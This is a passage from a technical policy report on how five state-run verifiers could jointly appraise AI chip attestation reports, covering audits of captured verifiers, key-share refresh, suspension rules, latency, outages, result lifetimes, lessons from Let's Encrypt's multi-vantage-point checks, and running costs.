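The IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, gives the status of the rest of the work as of 23 November 2026. A specification of the service's software interface was awaiting publication, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents. Many propose ways to record the actions of AI agents, and no title mentions appraisal by several verifiers.

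### Repeating a sample of appraisals

All five verifiers appraise every report, so the log shows where one differs from the rest, but not which of them is right. To find out, auditors have to repeat the appraisal from the stored evidence. They could rerun the verifier's own program on every report. More thorough checks, such as having an engineer examine the certificates, take time, so auditors would do them only for a sample. They should draw the sample at random after the verifier has logged its verdicts, because a captured verifier that knew the sample in advance would judge those reports honestly.

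Suppose 1% of C's verdicts are wrong. The chance that 300 randomly chosen verdicts are all right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so auditors who repeat those 300 appraisals have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% were wrong, they would need to repeat about 3,000 appraisals to have the same chance.

A captured verifier can avoid this by lying about only a few chips. If C falsely accepts 20 chips in A and judges the other 99,980 correctly, a random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including at least one of the 20. The auditors would have to repeat about 13,900 appraisals to raise that chance to 95%. If they checked a random sample of 300 each day, reaching 95% would take 50 days, but A might need the chips for only two days.

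Disagreements in the log are more useful here. If the other four verifiers refuse the 20 chips, C is the only one that accepts them. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, honest mistakes would produce this pattern for a compliant chip only about once in 200 days. The 20 chips are therefore almost certainly bad, and on most days an honest C would have accepted none of them.

False refusals are easier to hide. C already refuses about 1,000 compliant chips a day by mistake, give or take about 30, so 20 more would not stand out. But if these mistakes were random, C would refuse the same chip three days in a row only about once every ten days across the whole fleet. Auditors should therefore look for chips that C refuses repeatedly, then check whether a software fault is responsible. If chips use daily pseudonyms, the body that issues the pseudonyms would have to help link each chip's refusals.

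### Test reports with known faults

When nearly all chips comply, there may be no false acceptances for auditors to find. The members can still test the verifiers by sending them reports known to be faulty. Outside bodies check medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents are already known to the sender.

Inspectors would test the verifiers with genuine, registered chips that had deliberately been given faults. One might run unapproved firmware, another might have its debugging mode on, and a third might answer with an old nonce. Their reports should reach the verifiers by the same route as all the others, because a captured verifier that recognised a test would give correct verdicts until it was over. Each verifier would also have to commit to its verdict before seeing any others, or a captured verifier could pass the test by copying an honest one.

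If D's server accepts half of its reports without checking them, ten faulty reports have a 99.9% chance of exposing it. If it skips one report in ten, 29 faulty reports are needed for a 95% chance. But an honest verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of faulty reports has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 30 tests, so a single failure should prompt questions rather than a suspension.

Tests can also reveal bias. Inspectors could send reports from two compliant chips with the same firmware and settings, one registered in A and the other in B. If a verifier repeatedly refused only the chip in B, its operator would need to explain why.

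The Fina case is a warning about test material because Fina signed its test certificates with the same keys it used for real ones. The inspectors could keep a verifier's acceptance of a faulty test chip from counting by logging a hash of the list of test chips beforehand, telling the secretariat in confidence which results to exclude, and publishing the list afterwards.

Test reports will not catch a verifier that lies only about particular chips, such as the 20 in A, because it can judge everything else correctly.

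### Checking the verifier's own software

A verifier could prove which program it runs in three steps:

1. It gives the other members its source code and exact instructions for building the program. The build has to be reproducible, which means that everyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file with the same hash.
2. The other members read the code, build the program themselves and record the hash.
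3. The verifier runs the program in a secure part of a processor that can attest. The others check that the reported hash matches theirs, and that the processor releases the signing key only to that program.

An official in C could then no longer sign a false verdict by hand. But the official could still give the approved program a false list of approved firmware, so the attestation must also cover the lists and rules the program uses. A majority vote among copies of the program would not help, because they would all use the same lists.

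The verifier's attestation has the same weaknesses as a chip's, including dependence on the processor's maker. Deshpande and colleagues, who recommend that verifiers attest to each other, assume in their security analysis that nobody has stolen the keys that sign evidence and verdicts. A state might also refuse to show its code to a rival that could search it for flaws. The other states would then have only test reports and repeat appraisals to rely on.

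### Why being in the minority proves little

Zhang and colleagues propose handling unreliable verifiers with the Verifier Manager mentioned earlier, which lowers the reputation of verifiers in the minority. A relying party gives the Manager a short list of verifiers it already trusts. The Manager searches its database for a group that includes them and recommends verifiers from that group, favouring those with better reputations.

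Penalising dissent is reasonable when the verifiers in a group belong to one company or alliance and use the same reference values. They should always agree, so a dissenter probably has a fault.

Rival states don't meet those conditions. Suppose each verifier starts with 100 points and loses one for every minority verdict. A runs firmware with a hidden function on 50 chips. A and C are captured and accept the chips. E is honest but takes its list of insecure firmware from A's cyber agency, so it accepts them too. B and D have examined the source code and reject them. Each loses 50 points a day and has none left after two days. The service would then recommend only A, C and E, which were wrong.

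Whoever ran the service could also influence which verifiers the secretariat used. A fairer score would count only verdicts that can be checked against a known correct answer, either from test reports or from disputes the members have resolved. B would then gain points once an investigation confirmed the hidden function.

### Suspending a verifier

Browser makers decide for themselves which certification authorities to trust. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla chose to stop trusting certificates issued by Entrust after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Websites with older certificates were not affected. In the Fina case, Microsoft was blocking the false certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare alerted it, whereas Fina took about 18 hours to revoke them all.

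The secretariat is in the browser's position, but it acts for the member states and could hardly suspend one of their verifiers on its own authority. The members could let the governing bodies of any three of the other four verifiers impose a temporary suspension. If a verifier signed contradictory verdicts in the same round, the suspension could be automatic, since anyone can check the signatures.

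Permanent replacement should follow an investigation. The members could replace C or D with another state, but not A or B, because a rival that lost its verifier would probably leave the agreement. A would instead have to appoint new staff, rebuild its systems and create new keys under the inspectors' supervision.

During a suspension, n falls to four and the members must decide whether to lower k as well. The table uses the same 1% error rate.

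| Rule | Fewest verifiers that can pass a bad chip | Fewest that can block a good chip | Wrong refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 59 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 2,970 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 30 |

Keeping k at three preserves protection against false acceptance, and 59 wrong refusals a day are tolerable for a few weeks. With two verifiers suspended, both available rules are poor. The members should therefore have a standby verifier, F, that receives the evidence and logs verdicts but has no vote. F could take over within hours, and the members would already know how reliable it was.

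### Giving the remaining verifiers new key shares

If the joint result is a list of signatures, the secretariat only has to remove C's key from the list of authorised signers and add F's. With a threshold signature, C still has a share of the private key. The others can make that share useless without changing the key itself, by a method called proactive secret sharing:

1. Each remaining verifier chooses a random formula whose value at zero is zero. It privately sends each of the others the formula's value at that verifier's number, and publishes commitments so that they can check what they receive.
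2. Each verifier adds these values to its old share, including the one from its own formula, and deletes the old share.
3. Three of them jointly compute a share for F, using random numbers that cancel out so that nobody reveals a share.

In the earlier example, the key was 42 and the formula was 42 + 5x + 3x², modulo 97. If the new random formulas add up to 7x + 2x², the combined formula is 42 + 12x + 5x², which still gives 42 at zero. D's share changes from 13 to 73 and E's from 45 to 33, while F, as number 6, receives 3. The coefficients for D, E and F are 15, −24 and 10, and 15 × 73 − 24 × 33 + 10 × 3 = 333, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. If C combines its old share, 84, with D's and E's new ones, the result is 40 instead of 42.

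Old shares still work together, however, so if three may have been exposed, the verifiers need an entirely new key, and everyone who checks results needs the new public key. Refreshing the shares routinely, perhaps every month, would at least force an intruder to steal three shares between one refresh and the next.

### Which past results to re-examine

Investigators first have to estimate when the capture began, starting from the earliest suspicious verdict in the log. They can then recount every result since that date without C's verdict. An acceptance stands if three other verifiers also accepted the chip. If C supplied one of exactly three acceptances, the remaining verifiers must re-examine the evidence. They should also re-examine it where C's refusal changed the result.

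At the assumed error rate, about 59 compliant chips a day would have passed only because C accepted them. Over a 90-day capture, that would be about 5,300 of nine million results. A threshold signature doesn't show which members signed, so without a log of separate verdicts the members would have to re-examine all nine million.

The log may also be compromised. If a transparency service's receipt key is stolen, the IETF standard allows the service to return its log to an earlier state and issue new receipts. Verdict logs should keep the discarded entries in a marked archive, because those entries may include genuine refusals that someone would like to erase.

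Short validity periods limit the damage from a captured verifier's verdicts. The blog Unmitigated Risk argues that mandatory short-lived certificates would have cut the exposure in the Fina case from months to days. A verdict that is valid for one day does little harm after the verifier is suspended, although a penalty based on it could last much longer.

### How removal can capture the quorum

A state that controls two verifiers can use the suspension procedure to get the third vote it needs, or to make that vote unnecessary. Suppose A controls C, and A's hackers corrupt D's list of approved firmware. D fails a series of test reports, and the members suspend it in good faith. If they then lower the threshold to 2-of-4 to avoid wrong refusals, A and C can pass any chip. If they instead keep the threshold at three and replace D with A's candidate, A has three votes.

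Automatic suspension also creates a risk that an intruder with a stolen copy of D's key could get D suspended by signing two contradictory verdicts. Such verdicts prove that someone used D's key, but not that D did. D should therefore be able to return quickly with a new key once investigators confirm the theft.

Several rules would make this kind of attack harder:

- A suspension never lowers k. Only an amendment to the agreement can do that.
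- The members choose a standby for each seat in advance, using the independence test. D's standby could not be a state that depends on A.
- If a second verifier is suspended before the first has been replaced, inspectors check a sample of the chips that the remaining three accept.
- A suspension ends after 30 days unless the members renew it on the basis of published evidence.
- A suspended verifier continues to receive evidence and log its verdicts, although they do not count.

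E will often have the deciding vote. Suspending A would normally take B, D and E, while suspending B would take A, C and E. If A captured E as well as C, the three could already pass any chip under the 3-of-5 rule, but B's refusals would still appear in every result. If they suspended B, its refusals would no longer count officially, but its verdicts would still be in the log as an important warning to the other members.

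## Estimating delay, outages and running cost

Five verifiers in different countries will respond at different speeds, and sometimes one will be out of service. How much this affects an operator depends on the quorum rule, how long each result stays valid and what the operator is waiting to do. The response times, outage rates and staffing levels below are assumptions for comparing designs, except where a named source measured them.

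### Waiting for the third acceptance

Suppose the secretariat sends one report to all five verifiers at once. Including appraisal and travel time both ways, A answers after 40 milliseconds, C after 80, E after 120, D after 200 and B after 900. If all five accept, the 3-of-5 rule takes 120 milliseconds because it needs only three acceptances. A 4-of-5 rule takes 200 milliseconds, and a 5-of-5 rule takes 900 because it requires B's acceptance.

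A rule that requires both A and B also takes 900 milliseconds. The bloc rule requires three acceptances, including at least one from A or C and at least one from B or D. It takes only 200 milliseconds because D's acceptance can replace B's.

In the cascaded pattern, the verifiers work one after another, so the same five times add up to 1,340 milliseconds. This is true even if the members need only three acceptances, because the result comes from the end of the chain. The hierarchical pattern takes at least 900 milliseconds, because the lead verifier that Deshpande and colleagues describe waits for all the partial results before combining them.

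Refusals can also delay a result. If A and C refuse the report, the third acceptance comes from B after 900 milliseconds.

A low threshold helps even more when verifiers are slow only occasionally. Suppose each verifier independently takes longer than a second on 1% of reports. The binomial method used earlier for mistakes then gives the same figures for delays. Of 100,000 reports a day, about one waits longer than a second under the 3-of-5 rule, 98 under 4-of-5 and 4,901 under 5-of-5.

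Distance alone can cause delays of around a tenth of a second. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, simulated 16 servers spread around the world, using recorded network delays. The slowest link took 132 milliseconds in one possible quorum and 205 in another. They also tested a protocol that saves one round of messages but needs 13 of the 16 servers to agree instead of 11. In several regions, users waited longer than with the ordinary protocol, because waiting for the extra servers added more time than skipping the round saved.

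Gnan and colleagues got the best speeds by giving more votes to well-connected servers, or by letting only those servers vote. That makes sense for a company that owns all the servers. Rival states that did the same would give up some protection against captured verifiers to save a few hundredths of a second.

### Evidence, nonces and signatures

Producing and checking the evidence may take longer than sending it around the world. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a complete attestation took 1.16 seconds on average in tests on a server with an Nvidia H200 accelerator. The verifier ran on the same machine, so this figure includes no network delay. The tests skipped some checks that the verification software did not yet support for this hardware.

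*TPM-Attest* (2026) breaks down attestation time for an ordinary PC with a security chip. Signing took 2.1 seconds, and the network and the server's checks together took 0.7. If these proportions are typical, sending the same report to five verifiers adds little to the wait. Having the chip sign a separate report for each verifier would be much slower, with signing alone taking about 10.5 seconds on that PC.

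The verifiers need two exchanges to agree on a joint nonce, one for the commitments and one for the numbers. If each exchange lasted as long as B's 900 milliseconds, this would take 1.8 seconds. But they can publish their commitments hours ahead, and one nonce serves all 100,000 chips. If they produced a new nonce every minute, a chip could use the latest one without waiting.

A FROST signature adds two rounds, while a list of signatures adds none because each verdict arrives already signed. If A, C and E are the signers and each round takes 120 milliseconds, the joint result arrives after 360 milliseconds instead of 120. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a design in which several publishers vouch for what a robot can do, uses a plain list because its expected uses do not yet justify FROST's interactive signing. Quorus, the quantum-resistant scheme, needs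 up to 29 rounds, which would add about 3.5 seconds at the same speed.

These delays are tiny compared with human review. An engineer who needs half an hour to examine a disputed report takes 15,000 times as long as the third acceptance did. The engineer may also be off duty. Under the timetable suggested earlier, Friday morning's acceptance lasts until midnight on Saturday. If a fault stops the verifiers on Friday evening and nobody works at weekends, the chips lose their approval more than a day before anyone looks at the problem.

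### When seconds matter

If a chip's appraisal is due at 05:10, a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter for a daily compliance report, because the secretariat needs the verdicts by 06:00.

Seconds can matter when a data centre checks chips before admitting a job. Large training runs use thousands of chips together and cannot start until the last one passes. Suppose a run needs 10,000 chips and each verifier is slow on 1% of reports, as before. After a second, about 490 chips would still be waiting under a 5-of-5 rule, and about ten under a 4-of-5 rule. Under the 3-of-5 rule, there is a 9% chance that any chip would still be waiting.

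At $2 an hour for each chip, keeping 10,000 chips idle costs about $5.60 a second. A few seconds' delay is trivial for a run that lasts weeks, but waiting an hour for human review would cost $20,000. Short delays matter more to a service that starts machines on demand, because every customer notices an extra second or two.

A data centre can avoid most of the wait by admitting the job based on that morning's joint result, since this only requires checking a signature. To catch any later firmware change, the operator could request a fresh report while the job's data are loading and stop the job if the chip fails the new check.

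### How often too few verifiers are available

Suppose each verifier works 99% of the time and outages happen independently. A 3-of-5 rule fails only when at least three verifiers are down together, while the other rules fail with fewer down. The last column shows what happens if one verifier refuses to answer all year.

| Rule | Time without a quorum each year | If one verifier stays silent |
|---|---|---|
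| One verifier alone | 3.7 days | All year |
| 3 of 5 | 5 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 8.6 hours | 14 days |
| 5 of 5 | 18 days | All year |
| 3 of 5, including A and B | 7.3 days | All year if it is A or B |

A 3-of-5 group is therefore far more reliable than any of its members, while a unanimous group is much less reliable than a single verifier. The 3-of-5 group's five minutes of downtime a year is a long-run average. If each verifier's outages last seven hours on average, three verifiers would be down at once about every 27 years, for a little over two hours.

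The 99% figure matches the monthly availability that NVIDIA (2025) promises for its paid attestation service, which still allows about seven hours of outage a month. NVIDIA's calculation excludes maintenance, cyberattacks and gaps shorter than 15 minutes, so the service could be unavailable for longer. A state-run verifier would have to count outages caused by cyberattacks, since a rival might attack it.

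Outages are also unlikely to be independent. Intel offers a verifier for Nvidia chips that customers can run without sending the evidence to Nvidia, but it still relies on Nvidia's service for reference values and for checking whether certificates remain valid. If all five verifiers needed live answers from the same service, and that service worked 99% of the time, they would all stop for about 3.7 days a year, whatever the quorum rule. Even if only a tenth of each verifier's outages came from a shared cause, the 3-of-5 rule would fail for about 8.8 hours a year instead of five minutes.

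Each verifier can keep copies of the reference values and certificate lists and use them when the service is down. An old copy can miss a recent revocation, so the members should limit how old the copies can be. Local copies would also help with usage limits. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 it would limit requests from users without an access key. Verifiers would need keys from NVIDIA, and a state might fear that the US government could order the company to withdraw them.

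### How long a result should last

Chips stay approved through more outages if each acceptance lasts longer. If chips attest every morning and each acceptance lasts 42 hours, as in the timetable above, the verifiers can miss their deadline by up to 18 hours before any approval lapses. But a revocation may not take effect for up to 42 hours.

Suppose 500 chips pass at 06:00 on Monday, and at 07:00 the chipmaker discovers that someone has stolen their keys, and revokes the keys. If everything works, the verifiers refuse the chips at 06:00 on Tuesday, and those refusals cancel Monday's results 23 hours after the revocation. If the operator stops sending reports, or an outage prevents a quorum, Monday's results last until the end of Tuesday, 41 hours after the revocation.

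| Lifetime of a result, with daily reports | Longest outage it hides | Longest delay before a revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | None | 24 hours |
| 42 hours | 18 hours | 42 hours |
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days |
| 90 days | 89 days | 90 days |

The secretariat could shorten the delay by demanding new reports from the 500 chips at once and suspending any that did not answer within an hour. It could also publish a list of cancelled results. Everyone who relies on the results would then need to reach the list and decide what to do when they couldn't. Offline chips that check their own licences would miss the cancellation, so the lifetime is the only dependable limit for them.

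Nvidia's repair times suggest that a 42-hour lifetime is a reasonable starting point, though perhaps slightly short. Nvidia aims to resolve critical faults within 24 hours but warns that it may not always succeed. A 48-hour lifetime would cover a repair of that length. The extra margin matters less under the 3-of-5 rule, because two verifiers can be out of service without causing a delay.

The maximum lifetime of website certificates is shrinking. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limit a new certificate to 200 days, falling to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Certification authorities may also reuse an earlier check of who controls a website for up to 200 days now, but for only ten days from March 2029. The Forum, in which certification authorities and browser makers agree on these rules, also runs the closest working counterpart to a quorum of verifiers.

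### How the web checks one fact from several places

Before issuing a certificate for a website, a certification authority has to check that the applicant controls the site. It typically gives the applicant a random value to post on the site, then looks for it there. An attacker can defeat this check by hijacking an internet route, which means falsely announcing that traffic for the site's address should go through the attacker's network. The authority then reaches the attacker's copy of the site, which contains the right value.

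Many such hijacks affect only part of the internet, so the authority can check from several places, called vantage points. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, describe how Let's Encrypt, the world's largest certification authority, introduced the method in 2020. It required its main data centre and at least two of three remote vantage points, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, to see the correct value. In one test, the researchers hijacked the route to their own website. The hijack fooled the main data centres and Frankfurt, but Oregon and Ohio still reached the real site, so Let's Encrypt refused the certificate.

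The CA/Browser Forum made such checks compulsory in 2024. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) records no votes against and notes that existing systems already handled millions of certificates a day. Since 15 June 2026, an authority has had to use at least four remote vantage points, and the minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026. One vantage point may fail to confirm the main result if the authority uses two to five, and two may fail if it uses six or more. An authority that uses five therefore needs agreement from its main data centre and any four of the five.

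The CA/Browser Forum also tries to prevent common-cause failures. Vantage points must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that agree must span at least two internet registry regions. They may not share stored answers, because an attacker could then fool several of them by corrupting one answer. An authority may retry a failed check any number of times, but it may not count confirmations from earlier attempts. Similarly, the secretariat should not combine verdicts on different reports.

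### What Let's Encrypt measured

The extra checks hardly slowed Let's Encrypt down. The remote vantage points worked in parallel and usually responded faster than the main data centre. A single slow one could not delay the result.

False refusals were more common than the earlier assumption of independent mistakes would suggest. Birge-Lee and colleagues examined 451 million checks over 20 days in September 2020, and in 1.2% of them at least one remote vantage point failed to confirm. The 2-of-3 rule halved the resulting rejections, but about 1% of certificates still failed each day. Many owners succeeded on a retry, and 0.65% of the certificates were still unsigned at the end of the period because of the remote checks.

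If the vantage points had failed independently at these rates, the rule would have reduced rejections more than a hundredfold instead of halving them. They often failed together because the problem was at the website. About half of the failed confirmations came from address records, for example when some of a site's servers had not yet received an update. Others came from firewalls that blocked unfamiliar visitors, or from protection systems that treated several simultaneous checks as an attack.

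If a single verifier wrongly refused 1% of chips each day, 100,000 chips would receive 1,000 wrong refusals a day. The 3-of-5 rule would reduce that to about one if the verifiers' mistakes were independent. Chips in professionally run data centres should cause fewer problems than millions of assorted websites, but an operator's firewall could easily block three foreign verifiers at once.

Let's Encrypt found many of these problems before they did harm by first running the remote checks without letting them affect decisions. It then temporarily exempted 99 customer accounts, mostly those of large hosting companies that needed time for repairs. For the first six months, the CA/Browser Forum similarly let authorities issue certificates despite too many disagreements. The members of a chip agreement could run all five verifiers for several months before any verdict counted.

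More vantage points and stricter rules improve security. According to *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, the median resilience to hijacks is 88% with Let's Encrypt's arrangement, compared with 76% for a single vantage point. Two more vantage points in different companies' clouds would raise it above 97%. Requiring all of them to agree would raise it above 99%, but would also reject more genuine websites.

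However, a single organisation usually controls all of a certification authority's vantage points. Let's Encrypt put its three remote ones in Amazon's cloud partly to simplify management, and Birge-Lee and colleagues did not consider dishonest vantage points. Their results are useful evidence on speed, load and accidental refusals, but not on how a quorum would perform if A controlled one of its members. Repairs would also be slower between states, because no single engineering team could fix all five verifiers.

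### The load on five verifiers

The 500,000 daily appraisals come to about six a second, or just over one a second for each verifier. Let's Encrypt checked about 1.5 million certificates a day, and at 20 certificates a second, each remote vantage point used only about half a megabit per second of bandwidth.

The load will be uneven if all chips sign the same nonce and must report by the same deadline. If the reports arrive within ten minutes, each verifier receives about 167 a second. Even if appraising each report took the full 1.16 seconds that *EnclaveX* gives for a complete attestation, a verifier would be working on about 190 at a time, which a few ordinary servers could handle. Assigning groups of chips different reporting times would spread the load.

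Storage also costs little. If a report and its certificates take up an estimated ten kilobytes, each verifier receives one gigabyte a day, or about 365 gigabytes a year.

### Staff, secure sites and testing

Birge-Lee and colleagues estimate that a remote vantage point cost about $100 a month, excluding staff. Five verifiers would cost more than the $6,000 a year this implies. Let's Encrypt kept costs down by giving its main data centre a veto, so only that site needed a full security audit. No state would trust the other four verifiers on those terms, so all five would need secure premises and outside checks.

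Human work costs much more than computing. If staff spent one minute on each of 100,000 reports a day, a verifier would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. *Hardening X.509 Certificate Issuance using Distributed Ledger Technology* (2020), which describes a design where several people check each certificate request, gives the rule of thumb that spending more on trained staff makes the system more tolerant of failures. A chip agreement would have to reserve its staff for cases that software cannot settle. If mistakes were random, a second report would clear nearly all of the about 98 compliant chips that at least two verifiers wrongly refuse each day, and engineers would need to examine only those still refused.

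Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,700. Firmware analysts are also expensive, and their workload depends on the variety of hardware rather than the number of chips. Five verifiers that duplicate the appraisal would each need analysts for every type of component. Sharing verification code, as TrustMee allows, would save some programming, but an error in that code could affect every verifier using it.

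Security testing is also a recurring expense. The CA/Browser Forum recommends that remote vantage points be scanned for vulnerabilities at least every three months and undergo a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, at least once a year. A verifier that foreign intelligence agencies want to capture would need more testing than this.

No published budget covers a verifier of this kind, so the table is a rough estimate based on assumptions. It uses a cost of $200,000 a year for each employee, including overheads.

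| Item | Estimated yearly cost of one verifier |
|---|---|
| Six people on round-the-clock duty | $1.2 million |
| Six firmware analysts to maintain reference values | $1.2 million |
| Four programmers | $0.8 million |
| Four key custodians and investigators | $0.8 million |
| Two secure sites | $1.0 million |
| Security tests and outside audits | $0.5 million |
| Servers, storage and connections | $0.1 million |
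| Total | $5.6 million |

Five verifiers would cost $28 million a year, or $280 for each of 100,000 chips. Running a chip all year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, so appraisal would add 1.6%. If the true cost of appraisal were three times as high, it would add almost 5%. Most of the spending would stay the same if the agreement covered a million chips, so the cost per chip would fall to an even smaller share of the operating cost.

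Checking location could cost more than all the other appraisals. At the prices given earlier, five separate networks of timing servers would add between $12.5 million and $62.5 million a year, bringing the total to between $405 and $905 a chip. Inspectors' visits would cost extra. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found location signals cheaper than the other methods the Chip Security Act would allow, such as site inspections and sworn statements.

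### Who might pay

The chipmaker and its customers currently pay for attestation. NVIDIA (2025) offers its attestation services free for research and development, without enterprise support, while the service with the 99% target comes with a paid subscription. Nvidia has also taken on the site checks it announced in November, and CBS News reports that it created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president for national security risks.

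A chipmaker could fund a multi-state scheme in the same way and raise its prices to cover the cost. But the verifiers already depend on its endorsements and reference values, and they could hardly investigate the chipmaker freely if it also paid their salaries.

Each government could pay for its own verifier. A and B would probably insist on doing so, and $5.6 million a year is a small sum for a large state. The cost might lead C and D to accept help from a rival. A common fund for C, D and E would avoid this, as long as no member could withhold its contribution to influence a verdict. Paying several years in advance would make threats to withhold money less effective.

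Operators could pay a fee for each chip, as other industries do for safety inspections. The fee should be the same whether the chip passes or fails, since verifiers paid for each acceptance would have a reason to accept. But if A's operators owned 40% of the chips, they would supply 40% of the money, the same share that made E vulnerable in the members' first plan. The members should therefore collect the fees through the secretariat and fix each verifier's budget separately, so that no verifier would lose money if A's operators stopped paying.
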